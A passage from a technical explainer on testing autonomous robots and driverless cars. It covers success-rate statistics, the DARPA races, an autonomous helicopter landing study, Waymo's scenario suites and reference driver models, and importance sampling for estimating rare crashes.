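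China has gone further by setting numerical requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, reports that they call for an unloaded walking speed of at least 1 metre per second on flat ground and a 90% success rate when one arm grasps rigid objects. The strength of the evidence for a 90% success rate depends on the number of attempts. At 95% confidence, a robot that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts could have a true success rate as low as 61%, and it would take 29 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 90%.

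### Single skills and whole missions

Jacoff and colleagues suggest that a fire service could represent a building search with five tests, covering doors, stairs, hallways, handling objects and reading small targets. If the results are independent, a robot that is 80% reliable in each test will complete all five in a row 33% of the time. At 95% reliability, it will do so 77% of the time.

A robot's results on separate skills may well depend on one another. A robot that opens a door and leaves its arm extended will start the stairs top-heavy, and one that has searched a long hallway may have too little charge left to return. Tests of single skills miss such problems because the robot starts each one in good condition. When a robot fails a whole mission, though, these tests help engineers find out why.

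NIST uses both single-task tests and realistic scenarios. Operators first practise single tasks for five to ten minutes, then do sequences lasting 30 to 60 minutes, and finally use the same apparatus in a realistic scenario. Drone tests begin in an indoor netted enclosure, move to an outdoor one with wind and changing light, and end in a training scenario. Because the task stays the same, NIST can measure how much the uncontrolled conditions reduce performance. RoboCup (2021) describes a rescue competition for research robots that similarly follows repeated single tests with searches for simulated victims in a 400-square-metre maze.

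### The DARPA races

The best-known whole-mission tests are three races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised for driverless vehicles. The first Grand Challenge, in 2004, had a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than about seven miles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). A year later, five vehicles finished a desert course of 131.6 miles. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, according to Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge*.

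DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic. Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 to a qualifying event and let 11 start the final, which covered about 60 miles of streets and car parks on a former air base in California. The vehicles had to merge, overtake, park and handle junctions alongside one another and cars driven by professional stunt drivers. They also had to obey traffic law, and Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 officials judging them with copies of the California Driver Handbook. Six vehicles finished, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Boss, took just over four hours. MIT News reported one minor collision and said organisers had to remove a few cars that lost control.

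DARPA wrote that the race had proved autonomous urban driving could become a reality. That conclusion is fair, but the race did not show that the cars were ready for public roads. By the zero-failure formula, 60 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above one in 20 miles, while American drivers have about one reported crash in 530,000 miles. The winner was also the best of 11 on one day, and nobody repeated the race to see whether it would win again.

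The course was easier than a city in several ways. SPIE's *DARPA challenge video* describes the setting as a deserted residential neighbourhood, so no resident could step out from between parked cars. The human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots, and officials could pause the vehicles. The Stanford Racing Team, which came second, wrote afterwards that much more research and development was needed.

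A short driving test is enough for people partly because examiners can assume a lot, such as that a person who stops for a red car will also stop for a blue one. They can't assume this about software, which is another, less obvious weakness of judging a self-driving car by a driver's handbook.

### A helicopter that chooses its landing site

US Navy and Marine commanders certify helicopter pilots partly on whether they trust the pilots' judgement when something unplanned happens. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a study led from the University of Maryland, Costello, Jewell and Xu asked whether ordinary flight tests could justify similar trust in software.

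One study used records of 21 flights by a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted with a laser scanner and software for choosing a landing site. A safety pilot was on board throughout. The software had to find level ground with enough clear space around it, approach, detect anything entering the site, and either land or fly away by an escape route.

The first six flights, at a Marine base in Virginia, were scripted. The test team put equipment cases in known places to test whether the software would avoid them, and drove a golf cart into the landing site during the approach. To pass, the helicopter had to make 25 autonomous landings without the safety pilot aborting any for violating the requirements. It made 33, and it flew away when the golf cart appeared. Costello and colleagues concluded that it would have passed a developmental test, which checks a system against its contract.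 But they noted that the software stopped searching once it found an acceptable site, even when a better one was nearby.

The other 15 flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a desert base in California, mostly to support a real training exercise. Marines on the ground chose the landing areas, and the study compared the software's decisions with the safety pilot's opinion. On the first flight, the software accepted only two of four areas, although the pilot thought he could have landed in one that it rejected. It treated small shrubs and tumbleweeds as obstacles, while a pilot would have known that the wind from the rotor would blow many of them away. At a dirt runway, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags. The software classed them as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the pilot took over. He also had to land manually to deliver water to Marines in an area with a lot of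 vegetation.

Dust, which the developers had worried about most, caused no trouble. The helicopter landed by itself even when its rotor raised enough dust to hide the ground.

The study reports 46 autonomous landings in the desert, with none aborted for safety reasons. These figures are as good as those from Virginia, but they omit the helicopter's failures, which were landings that the software refused to make or that the pilot made for other reasons. None of the helicopter's decisions would have been unsafe, but it could not be relied on to complete the mission. Senior naval officers who certify pilots unanimously agreed that it fell short of their standard, and the study concluded that the Navy would not clear it to fly the mission.

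The 33 successes in Virginia support a reliability of 91% at 95% confidence, but only for similar sites. More successful landings there would have raised the figure without revealing the problem with tumbleweeds. The desert result has limits too. One pilot flew every test, and Costello and colleagues applied their pass criteria to flights that others had planned as a demonstration. Aurora had also programmed in wide safety margins, so a less cautious version might have accepted more sites, at some risk.

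Wear could cause a similar failure in a system that has already passed. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) simulated sensors with growing errors and found that the information eventually becomes too poor for sound decisions.

### Written missions in RoboMAX

The first tests could easily have included sandbags and tumbleweeds if someone had written them down. *RoboMAX* (Askarpour, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public collection of robot missions that records such complications. The collection began with 11 missions, mostly in healthcare, which the researchers wrote with robot developers and users.

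In one of them, a hospital robot visits every occupied room every two hours to measure patients' vital signs. It must see high-risk patients within the first 15 minutes, come back after five minutes if a patient is unavailable, and call a nurse or doctor if it cannot get a measurement or an answer. It must be sterilised after visiting an infectious patient.

The entry then lists sources of uncertainty. The ward may be so crowded that the robot keeps stopping, a patient's answer may be unintelligible, or the battery may run too low for the robot to reach its charger. The last part describes how the robots should adapt. Other robots may join in to finish on time, and if no combination of robots can do so, they must alert the site manager.

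RoboMAX is meant for researchers who develop and compare adaptive robots, and its entries are not yet certification tests. The submission form requires only a description and the contributor's details. The hospital entry gives deadlines but no floor plan, starting battery level, number of repetitions or pass mark. It also does not specify what the robot should do in some of the difficult cases, such as when it cannot reach its charger, so a tester cannot mark a run until someone decides.

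A hospital could fill these gaps by specifying, for example, a ward of 12 rooms with three high-risk patients, a robot that starts with 40% charge, an actor who mumbles one answer, and a trolley that blocks the corridor for two minutes. The robot would pass a run if it saw all three patients within 15 minutes, touched nobody and called a nurse about the mumbled answer. Thirty runs would take seven and a half hours, plus the time to reset the ward.

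### Choosing an exemplar mission

A good exemplar mission must be representative of the work the robot will do. The desert flights were more representative than the Virginia ones because the people who needed the supplies chose the landing areas. A hospital should likewise base the complications in its exemplar mission on records of real rounds, including failed ones, and update the mission when the work changes.

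A physical trial also has to be repeatable, so that a change in the result can be attributed to the robot rather than the test. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, quotes researchers who consider it impossible to reproduce a robotic set-up precisely in another laboratory. They recommend that each laboratory run both methods being compared on its own equipment. An engineer testing an update could likewise run the old and new releases on the same ward in the same week, which requires keeping the old release in working order.

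A mission is *discriminating* if better robots get better results. The 2004 desert race was too hard for any vehicle to finish, so finishing could not separate the vehicles, although the distance each one covered did. A pass/fail test that every robot passes has the same problem. It helps to include tasks of graded difficulty. In ManipulationNet, an online competition that NIST (2026) describes, robots put pegs into smaller and smaller holes, so the test can separate good robots from very good ones.

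The mission must be affordable to re-run, or operators will skip it after small updates. ManipulationNet lets teams compete from anywhere. AI scores their attempts, and experts check the scores. Full missions with actors or aircraft will always cost more, so it makes sense to run cheap single-skill tests after every update and save full missions for larger changes.

Finally, the mission should be *hard to tune for*. NIST says that its own tests are "not intended to surprise anybody", and wants people to practise them. That works for human operators, who learn skills they can use elsewhere, but developers may fit software to the details of one course. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with five practice attempts at each. They are then tested on ten new scenes per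 task, with different rooms, lighting and details, and keep only the notes and code they wrote during practice.

New scenes make a test less repeatable, because one set may happen to be harder than another. To deal with this, the hospital could publish the rules for generating a ward round, keep the particular rounds secret until the day of the test, and then run the old and new releases on the same rounds. Afterwards, it could publish those rounds for practice.

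## Building scenario suites for road vehicles from crashes and driving data

Much of the danger in city traffic comes from what other people do, so nobody can list most of what a driverless car will meet there, the way a hospital can for a robot on a ward round. Developers therefore take many of their tests from records of real traffic. They turn the records into *scenarios*, which describe how a traffic situation unfolds, and run the driving software through them, mostly in simulation.

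### Crashes, near misses and ordinary driving

Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, checks its scenarios against national crash databases to make sure no known type of crash is missing. But Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) at Waymo explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that crash reports contain little information about how the vehicles moved just before impact, and that some kinds of crash often go unreported. The company therefore adds near misses from dashboard cameras, from its own cars' logs and from *naturalistic driving studies*, in which volunteers drive as usual with cameras and sensors on board.

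Ordinary driving data is much easier to collect than crash data, and engineers can manufacture crashes from it by taking a recording in which a driver braked in time, deleting the braking, and letting the simulated car hit the one ahead. In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Olleja (2026) compared such crashes with reconstructions of real rear-end crashes in Germany. The crashes made from drone recordings of motorway traffic were milder than the real ones and left more time to react. Those made from near misses left about as little time as real crashes, but the impacts were still milder. An automatic emergency brake avoided more of the manufactured crashes than of the real ones, so a developer who tested only on manufactured crashes would overrate the brake.

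One reason is that in more than half of the real crashes, the car in front had not braked. The driver behind had approached a much slower or stationary car, for instance at the end of a traffic jam. Drones filming flowing motorway traffic rarely record this.

Engineers then sort the records. Waymo describes each conflict by the kinds of road user involved, where they start and end, what they do, and the signals and lanes around them. It discards combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or that fall outside the operating domain, then groups the rest by the type of conflict and the other party. For example, one group contains vehicles that cut across the car's path, whether turning left, turning right or going straight on. Engineers also note factors that could make a case harder, such as a steep hill, a low sun or a parked lorry that hides a pedestrian.

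### Words, ranges and values

Safety experts can discuss hazards using a one-sentence description of a scenario, but a simulator needs a number for every detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore defines three levels of scenario. The work was part of PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, and later standards adopted the levels.

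A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for every parameter. The table shows all three for a *cut-in*, in which another car moves into the tested car's lane just ahead of it.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the test car |
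| Logical | Test car at 60–130 km/h; other car 10–75 km/h slower; gap of 5–60 m; other car moves sideways at 0.3–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Test car at 108 km/h; other car at 72 km/h; gap of 25 m; sideways speed of 1 m/s |

Engineers can assign probabilities to the values in each range and set conditions that link the ranges. In one example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck round a bend, so the truck must stay ahead of the car, and lane width may depend on how sharp the bend is. Without such links, picking values at random will produce roads and manoeuvres that do not exist.

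Only a concrete scenario can be run, but it does not define what counts as passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing. The scenario specifies what the other road users do but leaves the test car's behaviour open, because the test examines that behaviour.

Engineers can also build scenarios from recordings. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how they find concrete scenarios in a recorded drive and assign each one to a logical scenario whose ranges include its values. If no logical scenario fits, they write a new one. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) takes this approach, extracting concrete scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways for a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

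A scenario called "concrete" may still leave parts of the test unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix only attributes, such as starting speeds, from those that fix the whole path of every vehicle. Two laboratories that agree only on the attributes may therefore run different tests. For example, another car might brake after changing lanes in one laboratory's test but not in the other's.

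### One cut-in in numbers

Some cut-ins are so close that no driver could avoid a crash. A fair pass criterion has to allow crashes in those cases but not in others. The usual solution is a *reference driver model*, a mathematical model of a competent human driver. If the model avoids the crash, the software must avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation, contains a model of a "competent and careful" driver for this purpose. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the model handles a cut-in. The modelled driver does not respond to the other car until it has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, if the cars are by then less than two seconds from colliding. The braking builds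 up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop.

In the concrete scenario, the test car travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 20, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. During the model's 1.15 seconds of delay, it shrinks by 11.5 metres. While the brakes build up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the difference in speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Full braking removes the rest of that difference over 3.9 metres. The model therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres at the moment the other car strays too far. For a difference in speed of *v* metres per second, the smallest avoidable gap in metres is

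1.45v + v²/15.2 − 0.1

The 1.45 is the delay of 1.15 seconds plus half the time the brakes take to build up.

| Difference in speed | Smallest gap at which the model avoids a crash | The same if braking starts half a second earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 9 m | 6 m |
| 36 km/h | 21 m | 16 m |
| 54 km/h | 36 m | 29 m |
| 72 km/h | 55 m | 45 m |

The software has to avoid the crash at 25 metres. At 18 metres, the modelled driver hits the other car with a speed difference of 24 km/h, so the software may crash and still pass. The last column shows how much this requirement depends on the assumed reaction time. If the authority had chosen a driver who brakes half a second earlier, the software would have to avoid the crash at 18 metres too.

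### How good is the reference driver?

Olleja and colleagues compared the regulation's models with real drivers. They used SHRP2, a naturalistic driving study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years, and selected 38 cut-ins in which the driver had to brake suddenly and narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed both cars' movements from video, then removed the real driver's braking and had each model drive instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

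The competent and careful model braked in 34 of the cases. In 27 of those it braked later than the real driver had, and the median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed three times, each time when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model's design is weak here because its reaction time is the same however fast the other car comes across. If the cars' sides are 1.6 metres apart, a car drifting over at 0.5 metres per second takes about 2.5 seconds to get from the 0.375-metre limit into the test car's path, and the model is braking well before then. A car swerving at 2 metres per second takes 0.6 seconds, about half the model's reaction time.

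The regulation contains a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently when a collision is still far off. It had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, five times by more than two seconds, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A model this cautious can make the test too strict. It may slow down for a harmless wobble and so avoid a collision when the other car swerves a moment later. Under the regulation, the crash would then count as preventable, although a careful human would have ignored the wobble and been hit.

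The comparison has its own weaknesses. The human drivers avoided every crash because Olleja and colleagues selected near misses. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also left out drivers whom the study had recorded as distracted or who swerved instead of braking. However, two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, an age group that tends to notice hazards more slowly. If these drivers were no better than average, as Olleja and colleagues believe, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, but the regulation's model braked later.

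The regulation uses the models only as guidance on which crashes are preventable. Olleja points out that the meaning of "guidance" is unclear, so a manufacturer may treat outperforming the model as proof that its system is good enough. The regulation also doesn't justify the values it assigns to the competent and careful driver, although a document from Japan's carmakers gives some background.

Waymo built a different reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, and so performs more consistently than any real person. Its reaction time is measured from when something surprising begins to happen, and is shorter when the surprise develops more abruptly. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road in real conflicts. NIEON can also swerve. The simulator tries braking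 alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. This gives NIEON an advantage over human drivers, who have to choose one option without trying the others.

Olleja considers NIEON promising because the start of its reaction time depends on context, but objects that it captures surprise and not urgency. A car 100 metres ahead that changes lanes without signalling is surprising, but does not require hard braking. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes new models from the European research project BERTHA, which represent a range of human driving behaviour.

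### Weighting by exposure and severity

Comparing a system with a reference driver shows whether it passes each scenario, but not how many crashes to expect on the road. According to Kusano and colleagues, developers can use either kind of safety goal under ISO 34502, a standard that sets out a process for judging automated driving by scenarios. They can cap the rate of dangerous behaviour, for instance at one event in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent every accident that a competent and careful driver would prevent.

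The two goals can lead to different verdicts on the same results. Suppose a company knows from its logs how often cut-ins like the one above occur, and runs 200 simulated tests in each of three gap ranges.

| Gap | Cut-ins per million miles | Crashes in 200 tests | Expected crashes per million miles | Chance that a crash causes serious injury | Expected serious-injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
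| Over 40 m | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 21–40 m | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.0025 |
| Under 21 m | 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.015 |

The software crashed in 31 of the 600 tests. Multiplying each range's failure rate by its exposure gives an estimated 0.4 crashes per million miles. Most of these estimated crashes come from the middle range, but six in seven of those causing serious injury come from the closest cut-ins, which are rare and severe. Under the reference-driver rule, only the one test crash in the middle range counts against the software, because the reference driver model would also have crashed in every case under 21 metres.

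The biggest uncertainty is in the top row. By the zero-failure formula, 200 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. With 2,000 such cut-ins per million miles, the software could still cause up to 30 crashes per million miles in situations that any driver would find easy. To lower that bound to 0.4 crashes per million miles, the company would need 15,000 clean tests of easy cut-ins. These would take little computing time to simulate, but a team that looks only for difficult cases would never run them.

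The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since published ISO 34505, which describes how to turn scenarios into test cases. Each test case must have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform to run on and an expected result. Developers first relate the scenarios to the system's requirements and operating domain, then select and rank them by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity. After the tests, developers are required to check whether each run matched its specification, whether the simulation was valid, how often the case occurs in reality and how much the whole set covered. The standard applies to systems that do the whole driving task, including those that may ask a human to take over. Xinhua's *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released* (2025) reports that China led the drafting of an international standard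 on this subject.

### The fatal crashes of Chandler

In 2021 Waymo published a test of its software in scenarios built from real crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected the records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb where the company's taxis operate. They left out crashes that Waymo's cars could not have met, such as those outside the operating domain (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021), which left 72. Engineers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved and then replaced the human drivers, one at a time, with Waymo's software.

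This gave 91 simulations. In 52, the software took the place of the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it took the place of the *responder*, who had to react. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made another four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, as in the original crash.

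The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because software can avoid crashes like those caused by running a red light simply by obeying the signal. The study shows that the software would not have made these 52 human mistakes, but not which fatal mistakes it might make that people don't. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the result as a full estimate of the safety benefit. They ran each reconstruction only once, without varying the speeds and positions they had inferred from police files. They also note that judging the software by so few crashes would risk fitting it to those cases.

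The comparison was also with drivers who had actually crashed, many of whom the police had recorded as impaired. In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, set a harder standard by simulating NIEON in the same reconstructions. In the 16 responder cases where the Waymo car had needed an emergency manoeuvre, the Waymo software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON by 84%.

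A lead of two crashes in 16 is small, though the software also had the lower injury risk in every case. If the software avoided 32 crashes as responder and needed an emergency manoeuvre for only 12 of them, it avoided the other 20 through ordinary careful driving, such as slowing down early. The comparison with NIEON leaves this out because NIEON starts with the speed and position the Waymo car had when the conflict began. This isolates the quality of the emergency response, but a system that drives too fast could also pass, as long as it reacts as well as NIEON would from the same speed and position.

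### Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo drew 72 cases from ten years of fatal crashes in one suburb. Its regular suite for such emergencies, which Kusano and colleagues describe, had more than 13,000 cases when the company was preparing to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In every case in this suite, the Waymo car responds to a conflict started by another road user. That road user was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of cases and a vehicle in the rest.

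Most of the cases begin on a test track, where staff act out a conflict at a safe distance while a Waymo car records it with its sensors. Mannequins replace people where even this staging would be too risky. Engineers then shift the other vehicle or pedestrian in simulation until a crash is imminent. The simulator also generates cases a track cannot provide, such as conflicts with trams. Engineers also run about 70 scenarios on the track with the new software to check the simulator.

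To pass, the software must have no more collisions in total than NIEON in each of the suite's 35 groups, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It must also meet both limits for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted chance is at least 5% when two vehicles collide, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. NIEON reacts faster in the cases with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those harder to pass.

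Judging results by group keeps good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. Within a group, though, the software is allowed to hit a pedestrian whom NIEON would have missed if it avoids another crash that NIEON would not have avoided. The collision count leaves out crashes in which another vehicle only hits the rear of the Waymo car, and the suite does not track what happens to the traffic behind the car after an emergency stop.

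Like exemplar missions, the scenarios have to reveal differences in performance. Engineers check this by slowing NIEON's reactions in steps and testing whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to the group. This concentrates the suite near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. Waymo's other methods, such as re-simulating recorded drives, cover the easy cases that dominated the uncertainty in the exposure table.

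The move to San Francisco shows how a developer can extend a suite for a new operating area. The company started with the scenarios from suburban Phoenix and dropped those with roundabouts and higher speeds. It then compared the areas and found that its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new ones. Crowds of more than 20 people within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often in the two city centres. Engineers added scenarios to match, including a pedestrian who breaks away from a crowd and one who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery van. Because light fog was part of the new operating domain, they also reran the whole suite with simulated fog.

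The software met the criterion in every group, but the paper gives no collision counts for the software or NIEON, so the margin is unknown. The paper's most informative result may be its check of the suite's coverage. Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to another road user. The suite had no comparable scenario for 106 of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't thought of. They added scenarios for the missing cases, but since the suite had lacked a quarter of the cases reviewed, it probably lacked others too.

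In one group of pedestrian crossings, the new release had more collisions than the previous one. It braked early and hard where the old release had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo made no changes because it considered the new behaviour more cautious and the group still met the criterion. That judgement may well have been right, but a release can get worse on a measure and still pass, because the criterion compares it with NIEON and not with the previous release.

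Waymo ran both the Chandler study and Collision Avoidance Testing on its own software in its own simulator. In Collision Avoidance Testing, it also chose the reaction time of the reference driver it compared the software with. The results are a developer's account of its own product, though the methods are detailed enough for an outside laboratory to copy.

The suite also does not weight its scenarios by exposure. Kusano and colleagues say that it is not meant to estimate a crash rate, and that Waymo combines it with other evidence before approving a release.

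### Combinations and the cases in between

The cut-in in the first table has four parameters. A realistic one also needs parameters such as road friction, light, rain and vehicle type. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, and at one second per simulation, a single computer would need 317 years to run them all.

Covering every *pair* of values, as in the delivery robot's kerb example, takes far fewer tests. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice has 100 pairs of values, which makes 4,500 pairs in all. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, one for each choice, so at least 100 tests are needed. A known mathematical construction uses 121. These tests catch any failure that depends on only two values, such as one caused by heavy rain combined with a motorcycle.

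The 121 tests miss most failures that require a particular combination of three parameter values. With ten parameters and ten values for each, there are 120 ways to choose three parameters and 1,000 combinations of values for each choice, or 120,000 triples. A test contains 120 triples, so 121 tests cover at most 14,520, about 12%. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 tests, which is practical in simulation but hardly on a track.

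Even testing all 10 billion combinations could miss failures between the tested values. Suppose the software takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, compared with the reference driver's 1.15. In the worked cut-in, it then needs a gap of 24.5 metres, so it crashes at gaps from 21 to 24.5 metres, where the reference driver does not. A suite that tests gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres will not reveal this, because the software crashes at 20 metres, where the criterion allows a crash, and passes at 30. Testers can catch the failure by first calculating the smallest gap at which the reference driver avoids a crash, then adding tests just above it, for example at 22 metres.

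Menzel and colleagues list this kind of boundary testing and combinatorial methods as systematic ways to choose concrete cases, but add that these methods do not show how much coverage is enough. A percentage of covered pairs also refers only to the listed parameters, so a suite can reach 100% without including a vehicle that reverses out of a driveway if nobody has listed that case.

Engineers can estimate the risk between tested cases by comparing the results of neighbouring cases. If the software stops the car with three metres to spare at a gap of 26 metres and with five to spare at 28, it will very likely stop in time at 27. But if the 28-metre test instead ends with the car hitting the other one, something other than the gap is affecting the result, and the engineers need more tests between 26 and 28 metres.

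Project Certus, a British research project led by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, has automated this. Its software starts with a random sample of scenarios, then repeatedly adds new ones where the system's performance is most uncertain. Mobility Engineering's *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance* reports that 550 scenarios chosen this way gave 77% confidence in the system's performance, while 2,500 spread broadly by a conventional method gave 56%. A technical sales lead at HORIBA MIRA wrote the article, which does not explain how the project calculates confidence, so these percentages are not comparable with the 95% in the zero-failure formula.

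The method also assumes that similar scenarios have similar results, which may not hold for learned components. For example, a camera system may detect a white lorry and a grey one but miss a silver one that reflects the sky.

Choosing tests according to the results so far also means that each software release may face different scenarios. Kusano and colleagues point out that this makes releases hard to compare, which is one reason Waymo keeps a finite set of scenarios. A developer can combine the two approaches by running every release on a fixed set and also searching for other failures. When the search finds one, engineers can add the scenario that caused it to the fixed set and run the previous release on it to find out whether the failure is new.

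## Simulation experiments that search for rare failures

The simplest way to look for unknown failures is to simulate ordinary traffic at random and wait for a crash. This requires no theory about where the failures are, and the share of runs that end in a crash gives an estimate of the crash rate. But almost all of the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving.

### Why random driving wastes runs

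As with deaths per mile, the precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes occur. If each run ends in a crash with probability p, the relative error after n runs is about 1/√(np). *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) simulated a car driving 400 metres at a time in ordinary motorway traffic. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million runs, of which about 30 would end in a crash.

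Their simulator was fairly simple. CARLA, a popular open-source simulator that also models cameras and physics in detail, tends to run slower than real time. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that pace, 190 million runs would take one computer 4,700 years.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how likely a safety measure, such as the time left before a collision, is to fall below a limit in normal traffic. Proving the software correct would avoid the need for sampling, but the paper argues that nobody can define correct driving well enough to do this. For example, a car may have to break a traffic rule to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it.

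### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x in ordinary driving, and q(x) its probability in the test. Statisticians call q the *proposal distribution*. Each run has a weight, the *likelihood ratio*:

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

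The estimated crash probability after n runs is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by n:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) W(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. If the test produces a situation 500 times as often as real traffic does, a crash in that situation counts as 1/500 of a crash.

Suppose one in 1,000 cut-ins is very close, and the software crashes in 10% of those and in none of the others. The true crash probability is then one in 10,000 per cut-in.

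| | Random sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins that are close | 0.1% | 50% |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 runs | 0.1 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.002 |
| Typical estimate after 1,000 runs | 0 | 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000 |
| Runs needed for a relative error of 14% | 526,000 | 1,000 |

The reduction in runs depends on knowing which conditions lead to crashes. Suppose another one in 1,000 cut-ins involves a motorcycle at a wide gap against a low sun, and the software also crashes in 30% of these. The true crash probability is then four in 10,000. If the test never generates these cut-ins, the estimate stays at one in 10,000 however many runs the team adds, and the error bars shrink around that wrong value. The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

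Even that condition is not enough in practice. If the test generates the motorcycles once in 100,000 runs, each of those runs has a weight of 100. In 99.7% of experiments with 1,000 runs, no motorcycle crash occurs, and the team reports about a quarter of the true rate with an apparent error of 14%. In the rest, the estimate jumps to about one in ten. The estimates average out to the correct rate over many experiments, but a team normally does only one.

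Drawing some runs from ordinary traffic is a partial safeguard. If one run in ten comes from there, no weight can exceed 10, and a motorcycle crash occurs about once in 31,000 runs instead of once in 333,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that efficient estimation often needs a proposal that covers several separate kinds of failure, and tests ways of combining proposals.

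Long runs cause a further problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. If the test makes each of 20 successive moves twice as likely, the weight falls to about one in a million. A few runs with larger weights can then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the proposal depend on the simulation's current state, so that it can, for instance, change a pedestrian's behaviour only when a car is near. On four systems, this gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

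*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If one run in ten comes within 5 metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, one in ten of those within half a metre, and one in ten of those crashes, the crash probability is one in 10,000. The method can estimate the probability of each step from a few hundred runs by copying the runs that came closest and restarting the copies with new random events. It doesn't require choosing a proposal, and in the paper's experiments it did better than importance sampling. However, it depends on distance being a good warning sign, and a car that fails to detect a lorry may show no sign of trouble until just before the collision.

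### Adaptive search

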